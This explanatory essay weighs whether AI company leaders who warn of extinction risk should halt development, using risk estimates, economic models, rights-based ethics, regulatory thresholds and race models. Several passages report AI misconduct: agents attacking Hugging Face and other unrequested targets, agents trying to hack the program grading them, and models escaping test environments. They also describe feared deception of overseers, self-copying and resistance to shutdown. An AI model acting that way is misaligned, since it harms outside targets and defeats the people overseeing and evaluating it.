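# Whether AI company leaders should halt products they believe carry existential risk

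## What do AI company leaders say about the danger, and what would halting mean?

The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Dangers of this size are usually called existential risks. These leaders are still building the technology, and people in the field have long argued about whether someone who believes it is this dangerous should stop. That argument reached a mass audience in September 2026.

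On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly everything.) According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

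Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than an hour and a half later. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, in a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that he considers the risk from today's models low; he fears successors that improve themselves. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blogger's account of the week, points out that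 Amodei had, the day before, published a plan to keep building.

A frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable yet built, is a neural network, an enormous set of numbers that turns an input into an output. In pretraining, which was Coxon's job, a cluster of computers adjusts those numbers for weeks or months until the network predicts text and other data well. Further training reinforces answers that people prefer and successful results, such as code that works. Staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous skills and for deception. The company then adds safeguards and releases the model, usually as a service on servers it can switch off. If a company publishes the numbers themselves, it cannot take them back. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line at any step. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in November 2024, "We don't make them. We grow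 them". The campaign group ControlAI has collected this and many other remarks, with their dates.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists three fears among the people building AI. The first is misuse, where someone gets a model to help design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. The second is loss of control, where a system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. The third and worst begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. If that happens faster than people can understand or contain it, it could lead to systems too capable for their makers to control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the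 AI platform Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

### What the estimates measure

On 30 May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had kept it short so that people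 who disagreed about the particular dangers could all sign.

Altman has mostly described the danger without giving figures. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In October 2025 an interviewer asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and he said yes. Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In February 2025 he said the view that there is nothing to worry about "seems insane" to him. Others have given figures. The table shows what each figure refers to, using the wording in ControlAI's collection and, for Hubinger, his own post.

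| Who and when | Figure | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | "Killer robots annihilating humanity" (his questioner's phrase) | 5 to 10 years |
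| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |

Only Musk and Hubinger put a deadline on roughly the same event. Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's lower bound, but it plausibly includes outcomes that most people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, so we can't tell from the two numbers which man thinks extinction is more likely. Legg's time frame starts only once human-level AI exists. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. Yet in June 2024 he said that he actually put the existential threat above 50% but held back that figure because other people think the risk is lower, so his public estimate is partly an average of other people's opinions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI,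 who called the current pace "frankly terrifying" in reply to Hubinger, said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

It is also unclear how much each estimate already accounts for what people will do about the danger. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "pretty high" but that he was optimistic because a high risk would push humanity to act. Amodei says the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make rather than being fixed. If he is right, a leader deciding whether to halt needs two estimates, the risk if the company continues and the risk if it stops, and nobody in the table gives both.

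Some critics would discard the probability estimates. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes an alignment lead's "10%" as an expert's measurement. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and asks what outcome is supposed to be similar to extinction. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and says people inside the labs have talked each other into believing it.

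Davila Montenegro (2026) is more careful in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. He argues that researchers can analyse a risk that has no historical frequency by studying mechanisms and testing components, but that a forecaster must define the event, state the assumptions and specify which observations would change the forecast. The figures above mostly fail that test, because they are reports of how worried somebody is. This is a serious defect for a legislator who wants the true odds, but it matters less for the ethics of halting. The ethical question is what a person who holds such a belief should do, and it arises even if they sincerely believe the risk is only a few per cent.

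### Whether the warnings are marketing

The sincerity of these warnings is therefore worth checking. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics have long suspected the companies of talking about doom to make their products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw it as either a blunder or "fear marketing". Amodei had faced a similar charge in January, when he published a long essay in which he rejected "doomerism" but said the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quartz read the essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement.

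Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei consistently asks for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every rival to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

The best evidence that these warnings aren't marketing is their dates. Altman's "greatest threat" post is from February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Musk had named AI as probably the biggest existential threat in October 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an end to the race, had no company to promote. In the book's online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they recall telling Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They add that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy,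 disinformation and economic harm but left out extinction, despite his stark 2015 post. If he were using extinction as advertising, he probably would have mentioned it to his largest audience. Coxon likewise says that executives sound milder in the press than in private. The heads of bigger technology firms don't act as if doom sells products either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up.

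The financial evidence is weaker. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt to raise the share price. But he had joined Anthropic only in July, in a role outside alignment, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but writing this didn't require him to give any of it up.

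Karpf's reading fits this better than either extreme. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it was not enough to delay going public. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a speaker's motives cannot show whether the danger is real, but motives do affect what the speaker owes. A leader who privately thought the danger negligible would have no reason to halt, and could instead be faulted for dishonesty.

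### The forms a halt can take

People who argue about "stopping" often mean different things by it. Some stops are small and almost routine. Fortune reports that after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring.

Withholding a release is a larger step, which prevents most misuse by keeping a finished model from customers. But staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the self-improvement that worries Hubinger may continue inside the company. Stopping a training run prevents the more capable model from being finished, although the company keeps its older models and can soon start again. A company that halts frontier development stops trying to build more capable models, either for a period or permanently. It could still sell its existing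 models and study how to make them safe, at least until customers left for something better. Closing the company ends both sales and safety research, and frees its staff and chips for rivals.

Amodei's alternative to all of these is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview published the day after his September essay, he said, "We need to slow down". Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay's proposal, according to Karpf. Amodei writes in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they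 could greatly reduce the risk.

A company can take any of these steps alone, or several companies or governments can take them together. If the step actually stops something, the first is a unilateral halt and the second a coordinated one. Positions that look inconsistent often concern different combinations of what is done and who does it. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause on developing the largest models. Musk signed it, but few people at the leading labs did, though the heads of three of those labs endorsed the extinction statement two months later. Amodei says a pause then would have given researchers extra time but nothing useful to do with it, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight, so by his reasoning extra time would be useful.

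Coxon proposes "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) also reports. The ban would temporarily stop frontier development, but it would not require Anthropic to close or to withdraw the models it already sells. Amodei's position depends on what would be halted. He opposes pausing development, but *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late November he said it may make sense to slow or stop certain deployments, partly to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

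In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He qualifies the last reason in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Read literally, this is a large promise. It makes no exception for rivals, so Anthropic would have to stop even if its competitors, or China, continued and even if the benefits were still to come. But it does not specify what Anthropic would stop, and the belief it rests on, that safe AI is possible, is very hard to dislodge. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan does not contradict that belief, because safe AI could be possible even if nobody is on track to build it. The Hugging Face incident persuaded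 Amodei to slow down but did not change this belief. His own 25% is also compatible with it, because he can think that safe AI is possible and that there is a one-in-four chance people will fail to build it. For a leader deciding whether to continue, the chance of failure surely matters more than whether success is possible.

To bring about a halt, a condition would need to specify an observation or a level of risk. The observation might be that the extra year or two has passed and the head of alignment science still says there is no plan, or that evaluators working inside the company cannot tell whether a model is deceiving them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research on its own as low, but with less confidence than before, according to Maxwell; a high rating in a later report could be another trigger. Companies could include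 such triggers in their published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Amodei's sentence contains no trigger, and its "we" leaves unclear whether the belief that counts is his, the board's, or that of researchers like Hubinger who already doubt that the company is on track.

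## May a leader expose everyone to such a risk for the sake of the benefits?

Suppose only one company could build frontier AI. Its leader could not defend going ahead by saying a rival would overtake it if it waited. The leader believes the technology might kill everyone and might also cure most diseases. Whether going ahead would be right depends partly on how the expected gains compare with the expected losses, and partly on whether anyone may take this gamble with other people's lives at all.

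### Lives lost to AI and lives lost to delay

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. A one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000. A leader who reduced the risk from 10% to 1% would still impose 80 million expected deaths, so the benefits have to be enormous for expected value to justify the risk.

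The benefits might justify the risk. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, a thirteen-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as would be expected from a 10% risk of extinction.

As a rough estimate from these figures, a year's wait would lose at most 62 million lives, or 0.8% of the people now alive. Waiting would therefore save lives on balance if a year of safety work lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, say from 10% to below 9.2%. That is a small reduction to require if Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The loss from waiting is probably smaller still, because new treatments would take time to reach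 people.

This count leaves out money, quality of life and everyone not yet born. Economists and philosophers have built models that include some of these.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The value Americans place on avoiding a risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth is worth that risk. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop using AI at once. Doubling the risk thus reverses the model's answer, and Jones says he made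 up both risk figures for illustration.

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, society should keep using the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), Jones's measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society uses the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction approaches an upper limit, and society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

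Jones then treats the decision as a single gamble, which is closer to what the leaders describe. He assumes that without AI, growth is 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that the society in his model would accept.

| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
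| 10% growth, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption, and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, lives twice as long, more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

Jones finds the results near γ = 1 unappealing. At exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Most estimates of how people treat risk put γ above 1, where wealth alone justifies only a few per cent risk of extinction. Hubinger's estimate, above 10%, exceeds that limit, as would Amodei's 25% if all of it were extinction. If lifespans also doubled, the limit would rise above both estimates. Longer life makes such a difference because the gain, like the loss, is in years of life, which don't lose their value as people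 get richer in the way that extra money does.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a much lower limit on acceptable risk when AI brings growth but not longer lives. With γ at 1.5 and growth of 30% a year under AI, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. I would give that figure little weight as the only argument for caution, because it depends on an extremely high value of life. The paper's formula puts satisfaction at zero when consumption falls to a minimum, and the numbers in its tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth some 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. People who take dangerous jobs for somewhat higher pay don't value their lives that highly, so Jones's limits are more believable.

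The bottom row of the table seems to permit almost any gamble because it gives more weight to the future. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving the death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and the future with AI counts eleven times as much as the future without it. Even with a constant number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk to achieve that. But these calculations compare building AI now with never having longer lives. If humanity could get the same medicine more safely a few decades later, the distant future would be much the same either way unless everyone died first, so concern for future generations would favour waiting. Jones likewise says that delay may be best where it can lower the risk, and his limits apply only once the risk can fall no further.

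### How long to wait for a cure

Bostrom's case rests mainly on longer life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch of superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

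That calculation sets launching now against never launching. Bostrom's later models allow the launch to wait while safety work lowers the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these results if the risk falls by a tenth each year:

- Starting from a 5% risk, it is best to launch immediately. From 20% the best wait is eight months, and from 50% it is about nine years.
- Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 20% to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries count for less.
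- If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait from 20% disappears. Adding a mild dislike of gambling with years of life (a γ of 0.26, from health economics) brings back a wait of about a year.

With all of these adjustments, someone who starts at 50% still launches at a risk of about 21%.

The waits in the first of these results are too short because the model overestimates how many people die during a delay. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. A constant rate doesn't fit most people alive today, who have a low risk of dying soon and a high one much later.

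The correction makes the optimal wait much longer. In the undiscounted model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k), where m₀ is the current yearly death rate, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19% for a death rate of 2.5% and about 6% for a death rate of 0.8%. At the lower death rate, someone who starts at 20% risk should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months, and someone who starts at 10% should wait three or four years instead of launching at once. So even a leader who cares only about people now alive, and who fully expects AI to defeat ageing, has good reason to wait at the levels of risk that Hubinger and Amodei describe, provided that safety work makes steady progress.

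Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. He leaves future generations for later work and notes that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be best once those generations are counted. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since a leader in a hurry may read it as permission.

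### Whether the people at risk could object

Jones acknowledges that models like his treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. On that basis, if a 4% chance of killing everyone is acceptable for the sake of growth, so is a policy that is sure to kill 320 million people chosen at random. Hardly anyone would let a company do that. A defender can answer that killing people by lottery is different from running a risk, but would then have to accept that something matters besides total harms and benefits.

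According to the rights-based argument, a leader who imposes such a risk wrongs the people who bear it, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Its premises are that the risk is grave, that these people have not consented and cannot opt out, and that the gains go disproportionately to those who impose it.

A leader who believes the warnings can hardly deny that the risk is grave. Lack of consent is a harder objection to apply, because a ban on every risk without consent would forbid driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, which gives way only when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving roughly meets this standard because the risk is small, most people both impose and bear it, and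 nearly everyone depends on the roads. Drunk driving fails it even though the driver could die too, and by the same reasoning AI leaders cannot excuse the risk by pointing out that they share it.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives individuals an even stronger position. In his view, an act is wrong if every principle that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so many small gains cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. Scanlon also denied in that book that a harm's low probability weakens the victim's complaint, though the probability affects how much care others must take. Applied strictly, this view seems to rule out a vaccination programme that saves thousands of children but will certainly kill one.

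In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposes to solve this problem by comparing each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. If the disease is far more dangerous than the vaccine, the programme improves every child's prospects, and its organisers can justify it to each of them, including the one who will die.

The leader's best reply to the rights-based argument is that nobody has a strong complaint if AI improves everyone's prospects. But people's prospects differ widely. Suppose AI would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with ten years left would gain from AI at any risk below 67%, while a ten-year-old with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. The risk reduction needed to justify a delay varies even more. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year,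 so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. An 80-year-old, whose chance of dying within the year is around 5%, would need a reduction some fifty times larger.

Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way. The old, the sick and the poor gain most from speed, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. This is a serious objection to the view that delay does no harm. However, his comparison with surgery fails here. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas an AI launch would put everyone at risk because some people are ill, and a healthy child cannot decline. The child can complain that somebody may kill them, and the old person that somebody withheld an experimental treatment. Both complaints count, but most moral views give the child's more weight, and a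 leader who launches at a 10% risk when another year or two would lower it has no good answer to the child.

AI also differs from the familiar cases because nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. Someone who lives near a nuclear reactor can move, though moving costs money, and many vaccination programmes allow people to refuse.

The claim about unequal gains is the weakest of the four premises. Founders and shareholders may become extraordinarily rich, but if the medicine works and becomes cheap, the largest benefits will go to people who would otherwise have died. Unequal gains are a better reason to distrust the leader's judgement. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the few people likely to make this decision, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, are unusually willing to take existential risks. In their model, a planner whose risk aversion (γ) is 1 accepts a 45%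 risk, while one whose γ is 1.5 accepts only 0.28%. Even if those figures are unreliable, no one should make this decision alone when it depends so heavily on their own tolerance for risk.

### What regulators allow elsewhere

Regulators set the limits on risk for reactors and aircraft. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites examples from both industries. British nuclear regulators call a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a plane that flew nonstop for a year would have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of such a failure.

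Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade, spread evenly, is a risk of about 1% a year for every person on Earth. That is 100 times the level British regulators call unacceptable and 10,000 times the level they call broadly acceptable. Even a proposal meant to restrain the companies would allow far more risk than either level. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, as judged by outside assessors, at a level such as 1% a month, or about 11% a year.

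The comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves and study past failures, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on alone, and recommend using them to help choose which dangerous capabilities should trigger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that AI developers mostly rely on such capability thresholds, or on how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which differs between developers. Still, Hubinger's estimate would have to be a hundred times too high for the risk to meet even the laxer British limit.

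AI and nuclear reactors also differ in their benefits. A country that refuses a reactor can get its electricity from another source, so it loses little by setting a strict limit on risk. No alternative to AI seems likely to cure ageing soon, and a sensible regulator might accept more risk for that. But the regulator would also have to consider that a reactor accident leaves the rest of humanity alive to recover and learn from it. I can't derive a precise limit for AI from these considerations, but it is hard to see how they could justify one near 10%.

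### Who could consent for everyone

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum. A majority would not satisfy Scanlon, since the people outvoted could still have a reasonable complaint. But democracies routinely bind minorities, including when they license reactors and require vaccinations, and a stricter standard would rule out those policies too.

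An elected government could give consent in this ordinary sense. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. The consent would mean something only if the government knew the company's real estimates, could refuse, and answered to voters for the decision. Failing to ban the technology is not enough, and no legislature has voted to accept a stated chance of extinction in return for AI's benefits. One government also cannot consent for the world. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and their Congress has no authority to risk the lives of Indians or Nigerians. An international agreement would come closer, although children and future generations would still have no vote.

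The available polling suggests that the public would refuse the current terms. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. But the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the survey covered one country, and the question didn't mention what people might lose by waiting, which makes it easy to ask for proof of safety. Haggstrom guesses that most people would find it absurd to be offered a 1,000-year lifespan in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, but he has no survey to support this, and the old and the seriously ill might answer differently. A company without rivals could put that choice to the public, along with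 its own estimates, and would lose only time by waiting for an answer.

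## What would one company's halt change?

If Anthropic halted tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would go on building, and a leader deciding whether to stop has to guess what they would do next. According to the replaceability argument, stopping achieves little because someone else would build the same thing. That argument could be wrong in either direction, since a halt might ease the competitive pressure on everyone or leave development to less careful developers.

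### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The outcome depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causes a disaster.

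A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the other teams' choices (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

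If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. For µ below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses safety Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. For µ below e, the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]. Above those limits, other formulas apply, and the risk falls towards zero as µ grows. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

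| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ, the importance of skill, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be skilled enough not to take risks. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the model's makers. They note, though, that secrecy can get in the way of trust between teams.

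A halt removes one team, and going from three teams to two lowers the risk in every column. The model therefore gives some support to stopping, but how much depends on whether its assumptions fit the real situation.

Safety work slows development. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs". Companies also know roughly where their rivals stand, because outsiders test every public AI system, although the strongest internal systems stay hidden. The race model is less realistic in assuming that all teams agree about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and a leader who sees little danger won't take more care just because a competitor has left. Teams also aren't equally hostile to one another, since American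 executives fear a Chinese victory more than a victory by an American rival.

### Whether each would stop if the others did

Game theory offers two models of the problem of stopping together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, even though both would prefer that both stopped. In a stag hunt, each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would too, and continues only because it isn't sure.

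The same level of risk can produce a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the enmity between the companies. Suppose two companies run a 20% risk if both race, a lone racer runs 15% because it faces less pressure, and both can build later at 5% if they halt together. They are equally likely to win unless one races alone, in which case it wins. With enmity at 0.5, a joint halt is worth 0.71 to each company, but racing while the other halts is worth 0.85, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With enmity at 0.15, a joint halt is worth 0.88, which is better than racing alone. Halting alone is still slightly worse than racing together (0.72 against 0.74), so this is a stag hunt. Below an enmity of about 0.11, a company does better by halting whatever the other does.

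So a leader who says "we would stop if they did" is claiming to care little about who wins. Altman and Amodei have both called for slowing down together, which fits a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to slow down. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said the chief executives are "desperate" for something to defuse the race and wrongly think that nothing can. If he is right, much of what the companies need is assurance that their rivals would stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties for breaking it.

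### When a halt lowers the risk

In a simple model, three companies are racing to build dangerous AI, and only the first to build it affects the risk. One careful company would build it with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and its two rivals would each build it with a 20% risk. If all three continue and are equally likely to be first, the total risk is the average, 16.7%. If the careful company halts, the risk is 20%, minus any reduction from its exit making the race less dangerous. The halt lowers the total risk only if that reduction exceeds 3.3 percentage points.

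In general, the relief has to exceed the product of the careful company's chance of being first and the difference between its rivals' risk and its own.

| Careful company's chance of being first | Its risk | Rivals' risk | Total if all continue | Relief needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 10% | 20% | 16.7% | 3.3 points |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
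| 1 in 3 | 2% | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| 1 in 3 | 18% | 20% | 19.3% | 0.7 points |
| 1 in 3 | 60% | 70% | 66.7% | 3.3 points |

The overall level of risk drops out. A leader who puts the risks at 60% and 70% needs the same relief as one who puts them at 10% and 20%. What counts, if only the total matters, is how much safer the leader thinks the company is than its rivals, and people are prone to flatter themselves about that. Amodei concedes that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He says every frontier company should act as if the worst one had been its own. A leader who took that to heart might put the difference nearer two points than ten, and would then need very little relief. (Whether a company may do something dangerous merely because others would do it anyway is a separate moral question.)

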